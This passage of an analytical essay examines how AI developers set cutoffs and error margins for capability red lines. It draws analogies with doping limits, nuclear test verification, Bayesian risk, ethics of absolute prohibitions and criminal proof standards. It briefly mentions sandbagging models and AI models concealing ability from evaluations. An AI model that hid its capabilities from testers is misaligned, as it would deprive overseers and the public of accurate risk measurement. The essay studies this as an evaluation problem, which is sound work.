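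The drawback is that some athletes above the threshold go undetected. An athlete whose true level is 110 would test above the limit of 120 only 16% of the time. Over ten separate tests, the chance of exceeding the limit at least once would be 82% if the errors were independent. As with the Soviet tests, repetition makes random error hard to exploit for long.

WADA sets the limits, and its Executive Committee approved the 2019 version. The limits are public, and German Sport University Cologne's *Decision limits for doping substances* lists the current technical document, dated 1 January 2026. In slides on WADA's 2021 standard for laboratories, Barroso explains that laboratories must apply a newly approved document before it takes effect if it would help an athlete, for instance by raising a decision limit.

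In effect, the rule lets some athletes exceed the threshold without punishment. The French rule isn't worded as a tolerance, because its exception refers to the decision limit. In the example, a result of 115 is above the threshold, but the laboratory has found no offence. The nuclear powers similarly agreed that a slight breach was not a violation.

WADA sets its cutoff above the threshold, but a cutoff that protects the public from a dangerous AI model goes below it. If WADA wanted to catch 95% of athletes exactly at 100 units, it would have to act at 83.6. It would then accuse about three-quarters of the athletes whose true level was 90, all of them innocent. Few people would accept that, because a false finding can end a career, while a missed violation mainly harms the athlete's competitors. Missing a dangerous AI model would be worse than a false alarm, because it could contribute to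 many deaths.

### Where AI evaluation differs

Seismologists could explain the main bias in their yield estimates. They knew why hot rock weakens seismic waves, and they could look for that rock without a nuclear test. AI evaluators have no comparable theory for predicting how much of a new model's ability their tests miss. They also lack an agreed unit like the kiloton, which is the same at every test site.

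Physics also limited how well a country could hide a nuclear test. It could in theory shrink the explosion's seismic signal at low frequencies by a factor of 70 by setting off the bomb in a large underground cavity. The Office of Technology Assessment judged this impractical above 10 kilotons, because nobody could secretly build a cavity that was large and strong enough. Nobody has established a similar upper limit on how much ability an AI model could conceal.

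Calibrating an instrument requires measuring something whose value is already known. The two governments could compare seismic estimates with the yield of an explosion they had measured on site, and a doping laboratory can prepare a sample with a known concentration. AI evaluators have only rough substitutes, such as the sandbagging models in the auditing game. The seismologists also warned that one explosion of known yield calibrates only the surrounding area with similar geology, and that a varied test site needs several. Each new generation of AI models may likewise need its own calibration.

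The treaty dispute also lasted long enough for analysts to check whether a record of more than 200 explosions looked like compliance, which they couldn't tell from any single estimate. Rerunning a test on one AI model can't replace such a record, because every rerun shares the same bias. To learn about that bias, developers need results from many different models whose true capability is later established. By the time they have 200, the models they most need to test will probably be far more capable than any of those.

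## Whether a margin and a confidence level fix a numeric risk tolerance

Nuclear inspectors who plan for a 90% chance of detecting a diversion also plan for a 10% chance of missing it. An AI developer that sets a safety margin and a confidence level is in a similar position, because it knows that some dangerous models will pass its cutoff. Has it then chosen a *numeric risk tolerance*, meaning the highest probability of a stated harm, over a stated period, that it will accept? The argument that it has runs as follows:

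1. To apply a red line, people need a cutoff.
2. A cutoff fixes the miss rate and the false alarm rate.
3. Those rates fix a probability of catastrophe.
4. Anyone who knowingly adopts the cutoff accepts that probability.

If all four premises hold, every absolute red line implies a numeric risk tolerance, and the developer's only choice is whether to publish it. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung come close to this conclusion in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), where they write that companies deciding whether to train or release a model "necessarily accept some level of risk", such as a 0.01% increase in the risk that a malicious actor will acquire a biological weapon. But it is much easier to show that a company accepts some risk than that it accepts a particular amount.

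### Rules without a written cutoff

A developer that judges all the evidence together, as Anthropic now does, has error rates even if it sets no cutoff. This is because any procedure that stops some models and clears others has some probability of stopping a model at each level of capability.

In the running example, the threshold is 60, the test understates capability by 8 points, and a cutoff of 43.8 misses 5% of models at 60. Suppose a committee has no written cutoff but in effect uses one that averages 43.8 and varies between meetings with a standard deviation of 5 points. This variation and the test's random error of 5 points combine to √(5² + 5²), or 7.1 points. The miss rate rises to 12%, and it is harder to calculate without a written cutoff.

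A rule avoids this only if it treats all models alike or depends on something people can measure almost exactly. A limit on the computing power used for training comes close, but Koessler and colleagues call training compute a "very imperfect proxy" for risk, so a developer could obey such a limit and still produce a dangerous model. An applied red line therefore still needs a cutoff, as long as "cutoff" includes whatever evidence would change the decision in practice.

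### One cutoff, a range of error rates

The error rates at a cutoff of 43.8 depend on the test's true bias, which the developer has only assumed to be 8 points.

| True bias | Misses at 60 | False alarms at 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.06% | 89% |
| 8 | 5% | 36% |
| 15 | 40% | 4% |

The developer doesn't know which row applies, so it has fixed a range of error rates rather than a single pair. A defender of the argument can reply that the developer should average over its uncertainty. If its uncertainty about the bias follows a normal distribution with a mean of 8 points and a standard deviation of 4, the average miss rate at 60 is 10%.

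The reply works, but it changes the premise, because the 10% depends on both the cutoff and how much the developer trusts its own tests. Another developer with the same cutoff and more confidence in its elicitation would calculate a lower number. An outsider who saw only the cutoffs would think the two developers were equally cautious.

### What a passed test leaves open

Suppose the developer did know its error rates exactly. Like a confidence level, they don't give the probability that a model which has passed is dangerous. For that the developer also needs the *base rate* π, the probability before testing that the model is beyond the threshold. With miss rate *m* and false alarm rate *f*, Bayes' theorem gives

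P(dangerous after a pass) = π*m* / (π*m* + (1 − π)(1 − *f*))

To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose every model is either dangerous, at 60, or harmless, at 50. The miss rate is 5% and the false alarm rate is 36%. If a developer tested 1,000 models at a base rate of 10%, about 5 of the 100 dangerous models and 575 of the 900 harmless ones would pass. The probability that a passing model is dangerous would be 5 in 580, or about 0.9%. At a base rate of 50%, about 25 dangerous models and 320 harmless ones would pass, so the probability would be about 7%.

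| Base rate | Dangerous after a pass | Dangerous after a trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.08% | 3% |
| 10% | 0.9% | 23% |
| 50% | 7% | 72% |
| 90% | 41% | 96% |

A fixed margin and confidence level don't guarantee a constant risk. A developer could keep the same test, cutoff and 95% confidence level for several generations of models while the probability that a passing model is dangerous rose about five hundredfold, because the models had come closer to the threshold. To hold the risk constant, the developer would have to keep lowering its cutoff or improving its test.

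Base rates are also hard to estimate. A doctor can look up how common a disease is among similar patients, but a new AI model has few predecessors, all of them less capable. The developer has to rely on trends and forecasts, and its staff may disagree about whether the base rate is 10% or 50%.

A dangerous model that passes doesn't necessarily cause a catastrophe, either. Someone has to try to misuse it, get past any remaining safeguards and succeed. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a capable group tries within a year, and a 10% chance that, if it tries, it succeeds because of the model's help. The chance of catastrophe from a released dangerous model is then 1% a year. At a base rate of 10%, a model that has passed has a 0.9% chance of being dangerous, so its risk of causing a catastrophe is 0.9% × 1%, or roughly 1 in 11,000 a year.

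Other plausible inputs give very different answers. If the chance of catastrophe from a dangerous model is between 0.1% and 10%, and the base rate is between 10% and 50%, the annual risk from a passing model is between 1 in 120,000 and 1 in 140. The cutoff and the pair of error rates are the same across this whole range. The premise that error rates fix a probability of catastrophe is therefore false unless someone also supplies the base rate and the chance of harm, neither of which is part of a margin or a confidence level.

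### The cost ratio behind a cutoff

An analyst can also try to calculate how much worse the developer must consider a miss than a false alarm. The calculation assumes that the developer chooses the action with the highest expected value, a rule that Jeffrey (1956) calls the Bayes criterion in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*.

Let *p* be the probability that a model is dangerous given its score. Clearing the model has an expected cost of *p* × (cost of a miss). Stopping it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × (cost of a false alarm). The developer should put its cutoff where the two are equal, so that at the cutoff

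*p* / (1 − *p*) = cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss

Bayes' theorem also gives the left-hand side as π/(1 − π) multiplied by the *likelihood ratio* *L*, which is how many times more often a dangerous model gets this score than a harmless one. Substituting and rearranging gives

*L*(*c*) = ((1 − π) / π) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

In the example, dangerous models average 52 on the test and harmless ones 42, because of the 8-point bias. For two bell curves with a standard deviation of 5, the likelihood ratio at a score *x* is exp(0.4(*x* − 47)), where 47 is the midpoint between the averages. At the cutoff (43.78 before rounding), this ratio is about 0.275. With a base rate π of 10%, (1 − π)/π is 9, and 9/0.275 is about 33, so the developer is acting as if a miss were about 33 times as bad as a false alarm. With a base rate of 50%, the same cutoff implies that a miss is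 less than 4 times as bad.

The ratio is a useful check on a confidence level that somebody took from a textbook. A developer might well think a miss 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, if a false alarm meant a few weeks of delay. At a base rate of 10%, it would then need a cutoff of about 35, which would stop 91% of the harmless models at 50. If it finds that unacceptable, it has to improve the test or admit that it weighs a miss less heavily than it thought. (The cost of a miss here is an average over all dangerous models that pass. If only 1% of them lead to a catastrophe, and the rest do no harm, a ratio of 33 means weighing the catastrophe itself 3,300 times as heavily as a false alarm.)

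The calculation also gives more than one candidate for the accepted probability. At a base rate of 10%, the average passing model has a 0.9% chance of being dangerous, but a model that scores just under the cutoff has a 3% chance. A tolerance is the highest probability someone will accept, so 3% is the better candidate. At a base rate of 50%, the chance for a model just under the cutoff would be 22%.

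A developer with no idea of the base rate could use a different rule. Jeffrey describes the minimax criterion of the statistician Abraham Wald, which is to make the worst case as mild as possible. Here that means setting the cutoff so that the expected cost is the same whether the model is dangerous or harmless:

*m* × (cost of a miss) = *f* × (cost of a false alarm)

Error rates of 5% and 36% imply a ratio of about 7. Wald proved that, under weak conditions, this rule amounts to assuming the least favourable base rate, which here is about one in three. Jeffrey calls the rule "the counsel of extreme conservatism or pessimism", though he thinks it may suit some decisions.

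So an observer who knew only the cutoff of 43.8 could attribute a ratio of 33, 7 or under 4 to the developer. The developer might also have no ratio, because it refuses to weigh costs or never thought about them.

### Declared, chosen and implied tolerances

The last premise is that whoever knowingly adopts a cutoff accepts the resulting probability. "Accepts" could mean several things. A regulator or company *declares* a tolerance when it publishes a figure. In American aviation, for example, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. A company *chooses* a tolerance when its staff work out the risk and set the cutoff accordingly, even if they never publish the number. A tolerance is merely *implied* when an outsider can calculate one from the cutoff only by supplying the base rate and the chance of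 harm.

Choosing a margin and a confidence level sets only an implied risk tolerance. A developer can knowingly accept a risk of 1 in 12,000 only if it believes the risk is about that size. A committee that adopts 95% confidence because other fields use it has no such belief.

A developer could also say that it considers the remaining risk too high but is putting up with it until better tests exist. This is a weak excuse for a company that releases the model, because it could have waited. A regulator could fairly say the same thing, since it must use the tests available.

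Failing to calculate a risk also doesn't remove responsibility for it. The philosopher Douglas points out in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science* that people are generally expected to consider the foreseeable consequences of their errors, which is why reckless driving is an offence. A reckless driver is to blame for the danger even without having a particular probability of a crash in mind. Critics can likewise blame an AI developer for a badly chosen cutoff without claiming that it secretly accepted a specific numeric risk.

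### Can evaluators leave the judgement to others?

Philosophers of science have argued since the 1950s about whether choosing a confidence level is a value judgement. Rudner (1953) held in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* that it is, and that scientists can't avoid making it. Evidence never fully verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it must be depends on how bad a mistake would be. For example, people should demand more confidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxin than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

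Rudner also wondered how high a probability the Manhattan Project's scientists had demanded for the hypothesis that the first atomic explosion would not set off an uncontrollable chain reaction, why they thought that probability was high enough, and whether they had consciously considered the question at all. The same questions are worth asking an AI company that reports a model below a threshold. Rudner quotes a statistics textbook as saying that the usual significance levels, such as 5% and 1%, became established without rigid theoretical justification. A company that borrows one of these levels is relying on a judgement made without AI in mind.

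Jeffrey replied that scientists should assign probabilities to hypotheses rather than accept or reject them, and let other people combine those probabilities with their own values. Suppose a scientist tests a batch of polio vaccine for live virus. The probability that the batch is safe might be high enough to inoculate pet monkeys but not children. A doctor and a vet could each use that probability to decide, but a single verdict of "safe" or "unsafe" would be wrong for one of them.

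The vaccine example is a good argument against using one cutoff for every decision about an AI model. A 3% chance that a model is dangerous might be low enough for a developer to give vetted customers monitored access, but too high for the developer to publish the weights, because published weights can never be taken back.

But the person who decides on release can't give Jeffrey's reply, because he holds that someone who has to act must combine the probability with the value of each outcome. He compares betting that the ice on a lake is thick enough with skating on it. A bettor can adjust the stake to match their confidence, but a skater can't limit how far they would fall in. A developer can sometimes limit the stakes as a bettor does, by starting with a few users, but publishing the weights is more like skating on the ice.

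The philosopher Isaac Levi raised a different objection to Rudner in the early 1960s. He separated deciding what to believe from deciding how to act, and argued that only the second requires a judgement about practical consequences. A scientist whose results are unclear can suspend judgement. An AI evaluator can too, as Anthropic did when it called its manipulation results inconclusive. But the company still had to decide whether to leave the model in use or hold it back.

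So evaluators could in principle report a probability and leave the value judgement to the decision-maker, though it is less certain that they can do this without making a value judgement themselves. Rudner anticipated this proposal and argued that a scientist who reports a probability accepts the hypothesis that this probability is correct, which again requires deciding that the evidence is good enough. Jeffrey answered that scientists need not accept that hypothesis either, but he conceded that his view needs a satisfactory theory of how evidence supports probabilities.

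Douglas agrees with Rudner and shows how early in a study the judgement can enter. In a 1978 experiment, researchers gave rats dioxin and examined slides of their livers for tumours. Over the next fourteen years, three groups re-examined the slides and reached different conclusions about the cancer rate. A pathologist who calls doubtful slides healthy makes dioxin look safer than one who calls them cancerous. An industry-sponsored re-evaluation of the slides helped weaken water-quality standards in Maine.

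Someone grading an AI model's laboratory advice faces the same choice with each borderline answer, and can limit the problem by scoring those answers both ways and reporting the range. If 52 answers out of 100 are clearly right and 8 are borderline, the score is between 52 and 60, and the decision-maker can see how much depends on the grading. The assumed bias of 8 points is harder to treat this way, because nobody knows its range.

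The philosopher Gerhard Schurz has suggested that scientists tell people what to do *if* they hold certain values, which keeps the two roles fairly distinct. In the running example, a model that scores 45 has about a 5% chance of being dangerous if the base rate is 10%. An evaluator could write that the company should stop this model if it considers a miss at least 20 times as bad as a false alarm. The chief executive would then have to compare the two errors openly, although the evaluator would still have to choose the base rate.

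### Starting from a stated risk

A developer could decide on the risk first instead of calculating it from an existing cutoff, as Koessler and colleagues propose for capability thresholds. The developer or regulator would state an acceptable level of risk, model the paths from a capability to the harm, and set the threshold at the level of capability where the risk would become too high. Koessler and colleagues observe that companies setting thresholds have mostly asked whether a capability could lead to large-scale harm, and have paid less attention to how likely that harm is.

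The same method can set a cutoff. Suppose a regulator wants the average model that passes to have at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe within a year. With the error model used so far, the developer would need these cutoffs.

| Annual chance of catastrophe from a released dangerous model | Cutoff at a base rate of 10% | Cutoff at a base rate of 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | No test needed | 45.0 |
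| 1% | 44.3 | 37.5 |
| 10% | 37.2 | 31.1 |

A cutoff of 44.3 stops about a third of harmless models at 50, while one of 31.1 stops nearly all of them. The stated risk is the same in every cell, so the regulator's risk figure does little to determine the cutoff until people agree on the other two numbers.

This is also the main objection that Koessler and colleagues consider. There have been few incidents to learn from, the worst outcomes are rare, and developers and governments each hold information the other lacks. A stated limit also gives companies a reason to produce low risk estimates. In the table, a company facing a base rate of 10% could raise its cutoff from 37.2 to 44.3 by arguing that the chance of catastrophe is 1%, and an outsider would find it hard to prove the company wrong.

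For these reasons, they recommend that risk thresholds inform decisions but not determine them. A company could keep a capability threshold that its own estimates suggest is too risky, if it has good reason to distrust the estimates or if the capability is very beneficial. That is understandable given how poor the estimates are, but it would let a company dismiss almost any unwelcome result. The exception for benefits also conflicts with the idea of a red line, which is supposed to hold regardless of the benefits.

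They still think a stated number is worth having. A company that commits to one in advance can't see an estimate and then decide that the risk was acceptable all along. It can also compare different dangers in the same units, whereas separate capability thresholds for cyberattacks and biological weapons may permit very different levels of risk without anyone noticing. Companies already make implicit judgements about acceptable risk whenever they release a model.

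Other industries don't offer an obvious number to copy. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, Koessler and colleagues report acceptable probabilities ranging from one in a million to one in 100 billion a year. It also matters which risks a limit covers. American regulators used to set separate limits of 30 in a million for debris, toxic release and blast from rocket launches, but replaced them with a combined limit of 1 in 10,000. If an AI company applied a limit of 1 in 10,000 separately to each of five dangers and to each of four models a year, the total risk from a year's releases could reach 20 in 10,000, or 1 in 500. The period matters too, because a one-year limit would leave out a biological weapon that takes three years to develop.

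In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) criticise companies for treating a model as risky if it crosses a line and safe if it doesn't. To improve the estimates, they propose *Bayesian networks*, which are diagrams of linked variables with a probability for each state a variable can take. One variable might be the quality of malicious code an attacker can produce with AI, and others might cover the attacker's skill or the target's defences. When evaluators learn something new about one variable, they can use the network to update the probabilities of the rest.

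Where data are scarce, the network starts from expert opinion, which it treats as a set of imaginary observations. Suppose an expert thinks that 10% of a certain kind of attack succeed, and the researchers weight this opinion as 20 observations, 2 of them successes. If 30 of the next 80 real attacks succeed, the estimate becomes (2 + 30) / (20 + 80), or 32%, which is most of the way from the expert's 10% to the observed 37.5%.

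Jackson and colleagues illustrate the approach with phishing and deliberately don't propose a single threshold. Phishing is a favourable case because it happens constantly. For an AI-assisted pandemic, nobody has 80 real attempts to learn from, so the estimate would stay close to the experts' first estimate. A network would still help people see which assumption they disagree about, but it can't yet give a probability of catastrophe reliable enough to decide between cutoffs of 44 and 37.

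### What developers have stated

AI developers have so far said very little about their risk tolerance. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the published frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria drawn mostly from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. No company stated a tolerance that combined the severity of a harm with its probability. Meta scored highest on setting a risk tolerance, with 22%, followed by OpenAI with 16% and xAI with 13%. Almost all the others scored below 10%.

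Several companies had described the severity of the harms they wanted to prevent, but none of them said what probability of such harm it would accept. OpenAI counted a harm as severe if it killed or gravely injured thousands of people or caused hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. xAI's figures for malicious use were more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. Meta listed specific outcomes, such as widespread economic damage from automated fraud. No company documented how it would set a tolerance, and almost none mentioned asking for outside guidance.

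The scores involve some subjective judgement, and they cover only what companies have published, so the review could not have detected any number a company uses internally. The frameworks have also changed since the review. Stelling and colleagues scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which the company has replaced, but the current version still describes the acceptable risk from chemical and biological weapons in words.

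Stelling and colleagues argue that a company without an explicit tolerance defines acceptable risk implicitly through the safeguards it chooses, which makes its standard hard for outsiders to examine. It is also hard to notice when that standard weakens. If a company raised its declared limit from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, anyone could see that it had become ten times more permissive. But if it has no declared limit and keeps the same cutoff while its models become more likely to be dangerous, the risk can grow tenfold without any change to the policy.

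## Absolute prohibitions when the facts are uncertain

A company could admit that its tests will miss 5% of the models exactly at the threshold and still deny that it tolerates any of them. Its rule forbids every such model, and each miss is a mistake in applying the rule. Similarly, the law forbids all theft, even though police solve only some cases.

This defence works best once everyone knows that a model was over the line. It helps less when the company has to decide about a model with a 1% chance of being over it. A rule that covers only models past the threshold doesn't specify what to do in that case, and the company can't avoid deciding, since holding the model back is also a decision.

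### What a ban can say about a 1% chance

*Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (Smith and Jackson, 2006) raised the problem of uncertain facts against moral theories that forbid certain acts, such as intentionally killing an innocent person, whatever the consequences. *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* (Huemer, 2010) describes three ways to extend such a ban to an act that has only a probability *p* of being the forbidden kind.

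If a defender forbade the act whenever *p* is above zero, hardly anything would be permissible. Huemer points out that someone who believed in keeping every promise could do nothing, because any action might break a promise they had forgotten. An AI developer would have the same problem. In the simplified example where every model is at either 50 or 60, with a base rate of 10%, a model that scored only 20 would still have about a 2 in a million chance of being dangerous.

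A defender could instead forbid the act only when *p* is exactly 1. No evaluation provides that much certainty, so the ban would never apply.

That leaves a probability limit *t* somewhere in between. Large enough benefits can justify the act only if the probability of a violation is below *t*. This keeps much of what people want from a red line, but whoever picks *t* decides how likely a violation may be. The limit still isn't a risk tolerance in the sense of a probability of harm over a stated period, because it covers only the chance that a model is past the threshold and not what anyone would do with the model.

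Some absolutists make the ban depend on intentions, which people may know better than the facts. A pilot who bombs a military target may be unsure whether civilians are inside but sure that he doesn't intend to kill them. This approach doesn't work for AI red lines, because a model that can design a pathogen is just as dangerous whatever its developer intended.

### Two skiers and ten releases

Smith and Jackson's objection to the probability limit rests on a thought experiment, which Tarsney sets out in full in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*. Two skiers are heading down a mountain on separate paths, and each is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people. A marksman can save each group only by shooting the skier who endangers it. His moral theory requires him to kill deliberate attackers in defence of others but absolutely forbids killing someone who is a threat by accident.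 He can't tell whether the skiers know what they are doing.

Suppose *t* is 10% and each skier, independently, has a 9% chance of being innocent. Under the theory, the marksman should shoot each skier when the shots are considered separately. But he should not shoot both, because the chance of killing at least one innocent person is then 1 − 0.91², or about 17%. If he could kill both skiers with a single bullet, the same two people would die, and it would be odd if the right verdict depended on the number of bullets.

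Some acts do become wrong in combination. In another of Huemer's examples, a bomb disposal expert can safely cut either the red wire or the blue wire, but cutting both sets off the bomb. The skiers are different because shooting one has no effect on whether the other is innocent.

Now suppose a regulator approves ten AI models, each with a 1% chance of being past the threshold. The chance that at least one of them is past it is

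1 − 0.99¹⁰ = 9.6%

With *t* at 5%, the regulator may approve any one of the ten models but not all of them, because the probability that at least one is over the line passes 5% with the sixth. By the 69th approval, that probability exceeds 50%. In *Deontological decision theory*, Barrington (2022) argues that ignoring small probabilities has serious drawbacks, partly because the outcome depends on how a person divides up the possibilities. Here, the regulator would ignore the risk from each of the ten releases if it assessed them separately, but would find the combined risk too large if it assessed them together.

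The 9.6% figure holds only if the ten evaluations err independently. If they share one blind spot, so that either all ten models are over the line or none is, the chance of at least one crossing stays at 1%, but a crossing then means ten dangerous models are in use instead of one. The expected number of dangerous models is 0.1 in both cases. A regulator that limited only the chance of at least one crossing would therefore treat evaluations with a shared blind spot as safer, which is a good reason to track the expected number too.

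### Counting each person's risk separately

The philosophers Ron Aboodi, Adi Borer and David Enoch defended the probability limit in 2008 by considering whom a ban protects. If it protects individuals, each skier can object only to his own 9% chance of being killed while innocent. Neither skier faces the combined 17% chance, so neither can object to it, and the marksman may shoot both.

This reply fails for most AI red lines. An engineered pandemic could kill almost anyone, so the same people bear the risk from all ten releases, and each can object to the total risk. Huemer recognized that the reply fails when several acts endanger the same person, though he suggested such cases are rarer. They are the normal case for catastrophic AI capabilities. The reply might still work for narrower harms, for instance if each of the ten models threatened the customers of a different bank.

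Huemer also objects that a limit on each person's risk permits almost any act that spreads the danger widely enough. He imagines a soldier who can end a just war in one of two ways. He can shoot a man who has a 10.1% chance of being an innocent civilian, or he can let a computer pick one of ten cities at random and destroy it, killing a million people. Under a limit of 10% per person, the soldier may not shoot the man but may destroy the city. Similarly, a limit of 1 in 10,000 per person would allow an AI release that was certain to kill 800,000 randomly selected people out of 8 billion.

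### Treating many releases as one decision

Patrick Hawley's reply, also from 2008, suits a regulator better. In his procedure, the marksman first rules out every option with more than a *t* chance of breaking the ban, then chooses among the rest on other grounds. Shooting both skiers counts as a single option, and its risk exceeds *t*, so the marksman may shoot only one. The procedure leaves no permitted option when every option exceeds the limit, as might happen to a doctor who must treat thirty patients with drugs that could harm any of them. A regulator is rarely in that position because it can usually refuse a release.

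To apply Hawley's procedure, a regulator would keep a running total of the risk from the releases it approves. If it expected ten releases and wanted at most a 5% chance of any crossing, it could allow each about 0.5%. If developers could only get the chance down to 1% per release, the regulator could approve five of the ten. It would probably choose them by their benefits, but only among sets of releases that fit within the 5% limit.

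Huemer thinks limits on a total lead to absurd results, because what one person may do then depends on what others have done. One jury might convict at a 95% probability of guilt, while another would need 99% because it had already convicted someone in an earlier trial. That would be unfair to defendants, who deserve the same standard. This kind of dependence is less troubling for companies. A fishing boat may have to stay in port because other boats have used up the season's quota, and few people find that absurd.

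Choosing the period a limit covers is harder. A limit of 5% a year allows a 64% chance of at least one crossing over twenty years. A limit for all time would require releases to keep getting safer indefinitely. Huemer imagines courts so careful that they convict only when the chance of innocence is a thousandth of *t*. If *t* is 5%, the chance that they have convicted at least one innocent person would still exceed *t* after about 1,000 convictions. Hawley's procedure therefore works only after someone has chosen a period, which the ban itself doesn't specify.

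Tarsney takes the opposite approach and judges each choice separately. The marksman may shoot each skier, and the pair of shots needs no further test. Even a single bullet counts as two choices if he could have shot the skiers one at a time. But if one bullet through both is the only way to save anyone, Tarsney's view forbids it, which he admits is extremely counterintuitive. The AI counterpart would be a general-purpose model with a 1% chance of having each of ten dangerous skills. With *t* at 5%, a regulator would have to block this model but could approve ten specialised models, each with a 1% chance of having one of the skills, although the public would face the same ten risks. An individual may be able to defend judging each choice alone, but a regulator whose job is to limit the total danger can't.

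Tarsney has a better answer to the complaint that any value of *t* is arbitrary. Suppose that releasing a dangerous model is the worst outcome, that holding back a dangerous one is the best, and that the ordinary benefits of a harmless model fall in between. If the model is at least 50% likely to be dangerous, holding it back is at least as likely as releasing it to reach any given level of that ranking, and more likely to avoid the worst outcome. Nobody who accepts the ranking could then justify release, however large the benefits. This shows only that *t* can't be above 50%. Tarsney agrees that a judge shouldn't accept a 49% chance of punishing an innocent person, and he allows for stricter principles.

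### Strict priority and capped benefits

Rules that rank one goal above all others have a related problem. Huemer's example is a donor who thinks that one artistic masterpiece is worth more than any amount of ordinary welfare. The donor has $20,000, and two artists each need $10,000 to keep working. Each artist's chance of producing a masterpiece is slightly below *t*. If the donor considers each gift separately, the money should go to the poor, but if the donor considers both together, the chance of at least one masterpiece exceeds *t* and the artists should get all the money.

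A company that gives preventing catastrophe strict priority over profit could make the same mistake with safeguards. Suppose it considers ten safeguards, each with a 1% chance of preventing a catastrophe, and ignores chances below 5%. None would justify any delay if judged alone, but together they have a 9.6% chance of preventing a catastrophe and should take priority over any profit.

Huemer solves the accumulation puzzle by giving up strict priority. If certainly breaking a rule has weight *W*, a probability *p* of breaking it has weight *p* × *W*. But this also removes the red line, because a benefit larger than *W* would justify releasing a model known to be past the threshold, and defenders of red lines deny that any benefit is large enough to justify that.

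Lee-Stronach, in *Morality, Uncertainty*, proves that a ban with a fixed risk limit on each act, judged without regard to the alternatives, can't meet a few plausible conditions, including that morally equivalent acts get the same verdict. Rules that compare the available options can meet them, so a defender of absolute prohibitions could adopt one of those instead. One such rule minimises expected wrongdoing and considers benefits only to break ties. It is consistent but very severe. Holding a model back nearly always carries less risk of crossing the line than releasing it, so a developer who followed this rule would release almost nothing.

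Another rule caps how much benefits can count. Suppose releasing a model past the threshold counts as a loss of 100, while the benefits of a release can approach 1 but never reach it. No benefit can then justify releasing a model that is certainly past the threshold. If a model has a 0.5% chance of being past it, the expected loss is 0.5, which large benefits can outweigh, but at 1% or more no benefit is large enough. The rule therefore resembles a probability limit that is stricter for less useful models. If the cap applies to all releases together, each new release adds less benefit than the last but just as much expected loss, so a regulator eventually has to stop approving them. Lazar and Lee-Stronach (2019), in *Axiological Absolutism and Risk*, likewise argue that absolutists can handle risk with orthodox expected utility theory.

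Lee-Stronach justifies the cap by arguing that the moral value of doing good depends on not doing wrong to achieve it, so happiness produced by torturing a child counts for little or nothing in the torturer's favour. The argument is persuasive about torture, but less persuasive about a patient cured with the help of a model that had a small chance of being past a threshold, since the cure is worth as much to the patient as any other cure.

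### Proof beyond reasonable doubt

Criminal courts also combine a strict prohibition with fallible evidence. Hardly anyone believes that a state may punish a person it knows to be innocent, yet courts convict on proof beyond reasonable doubt, not certainty. If juries convicted 10,000 defendants who each had a 1% chance of being innocent, roughly 100 of those convicted would be innocent. Huemer argues that if knowingly punishing the innocent is always wrong, it seems equally wrong to set up a system that will predictably punish some innocent people.

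The legal scholar Laurence Tribe rejected that step in 1971. He saw a difference between tolerating a system in which juries convict perhaps one innocent person in a hundred, despite trying to avoid every mistake, and telling juries to aim for a 1% error rate. Jurors who are as sure as they can be don't intend to convict an innocent person, but jurors who convict while acknowledging a 1 in 20 chance of innocence have decided to risk this defendant's rights for the safety of others. Tribe thought that a trial should express respect for the accused, and that openly stating an acceptable error rate would damage that respect even if everyone already knew that errors happen.

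American courts have largely avoided defining "beyond a reasonable doubt" with numbers. *Taking Beyond a Reasonable Doubt Seriously* notes that many appellate courts have cautioned trial judges not to explain the phrase to juries at all, and calls this astonishing.

Justice Harlan of the US Supreme Court took a different view of the standard in 1970. He wrote that the standard of proof affects how often courts convict the innocent compared with how often they free the guilty, and that the choice of standard should reflect how harmful society considers each error. Pi, Parisi and Luppi (2020) go further in *Quantifying Reasonable Doubt*. They define reasonable doubt as the standard that minimises the total expected social cost of the two errors. If convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, for example, a jury should convict when the probability of guilt is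 above 10/11, or about 91%. (Far fewer than 9% of those convicted would be innocent if the evidence in most cases were much stronger than that.)

Harlan is surely right that the choice of standard affects the two error rates. Tribe can accept this, because he objected mainly to using numbers in individual trials and had somewhat more hope for mathematics in designing trial procedure. A company that sets one cutoff for all its future models is designing a procedure, so Tribe's argument gives it little reason to avoid estimating the error rates. Tribe also relied on the fact that trials inevitably produce some mistakes. Society can't do without trials, but a company can usually delay a release. In AI, the people at risk from a miss are members of the public, who might well feel more respected if the company told them the odds.

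The comparison helps the defender of red lines more when an error is discovered. A court that learns it has convicted an innocent person should free them, even if the jury did nothing wrong. Likewise, a company whose rule is a real prohibition should withdraw a model that later proves to be past the threshold. If the company had merely accepted a 5% miss rate, one discovered miss would fall within that rate and require no action. Anthropic's first policy came close to a prohibition in this respect, because it committed the company to stop offering an under-tested model to new customers.

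### What researchers think of fixed lines

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from leading AI companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Field and colleagues loosely defined a red line as a limit that should trigger a big response from developers or governments if a system crosses it. The interviewees disagreed about whether red lines are a good idea for automated AI research, although 20 of the 25 considered that automation one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Field and colleagues invited 182 people and did not choose them at random, so the interviews are more useful for the reasons researchers gave than for estimating how common their views are.

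A former researcher at a leading company summed up the case for red lines well by calling them "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". A crude rule will sometimes block a harmless model, but a developer can't win an exemption by describing the model's benefits, and other people can see whether the developer obeyed.

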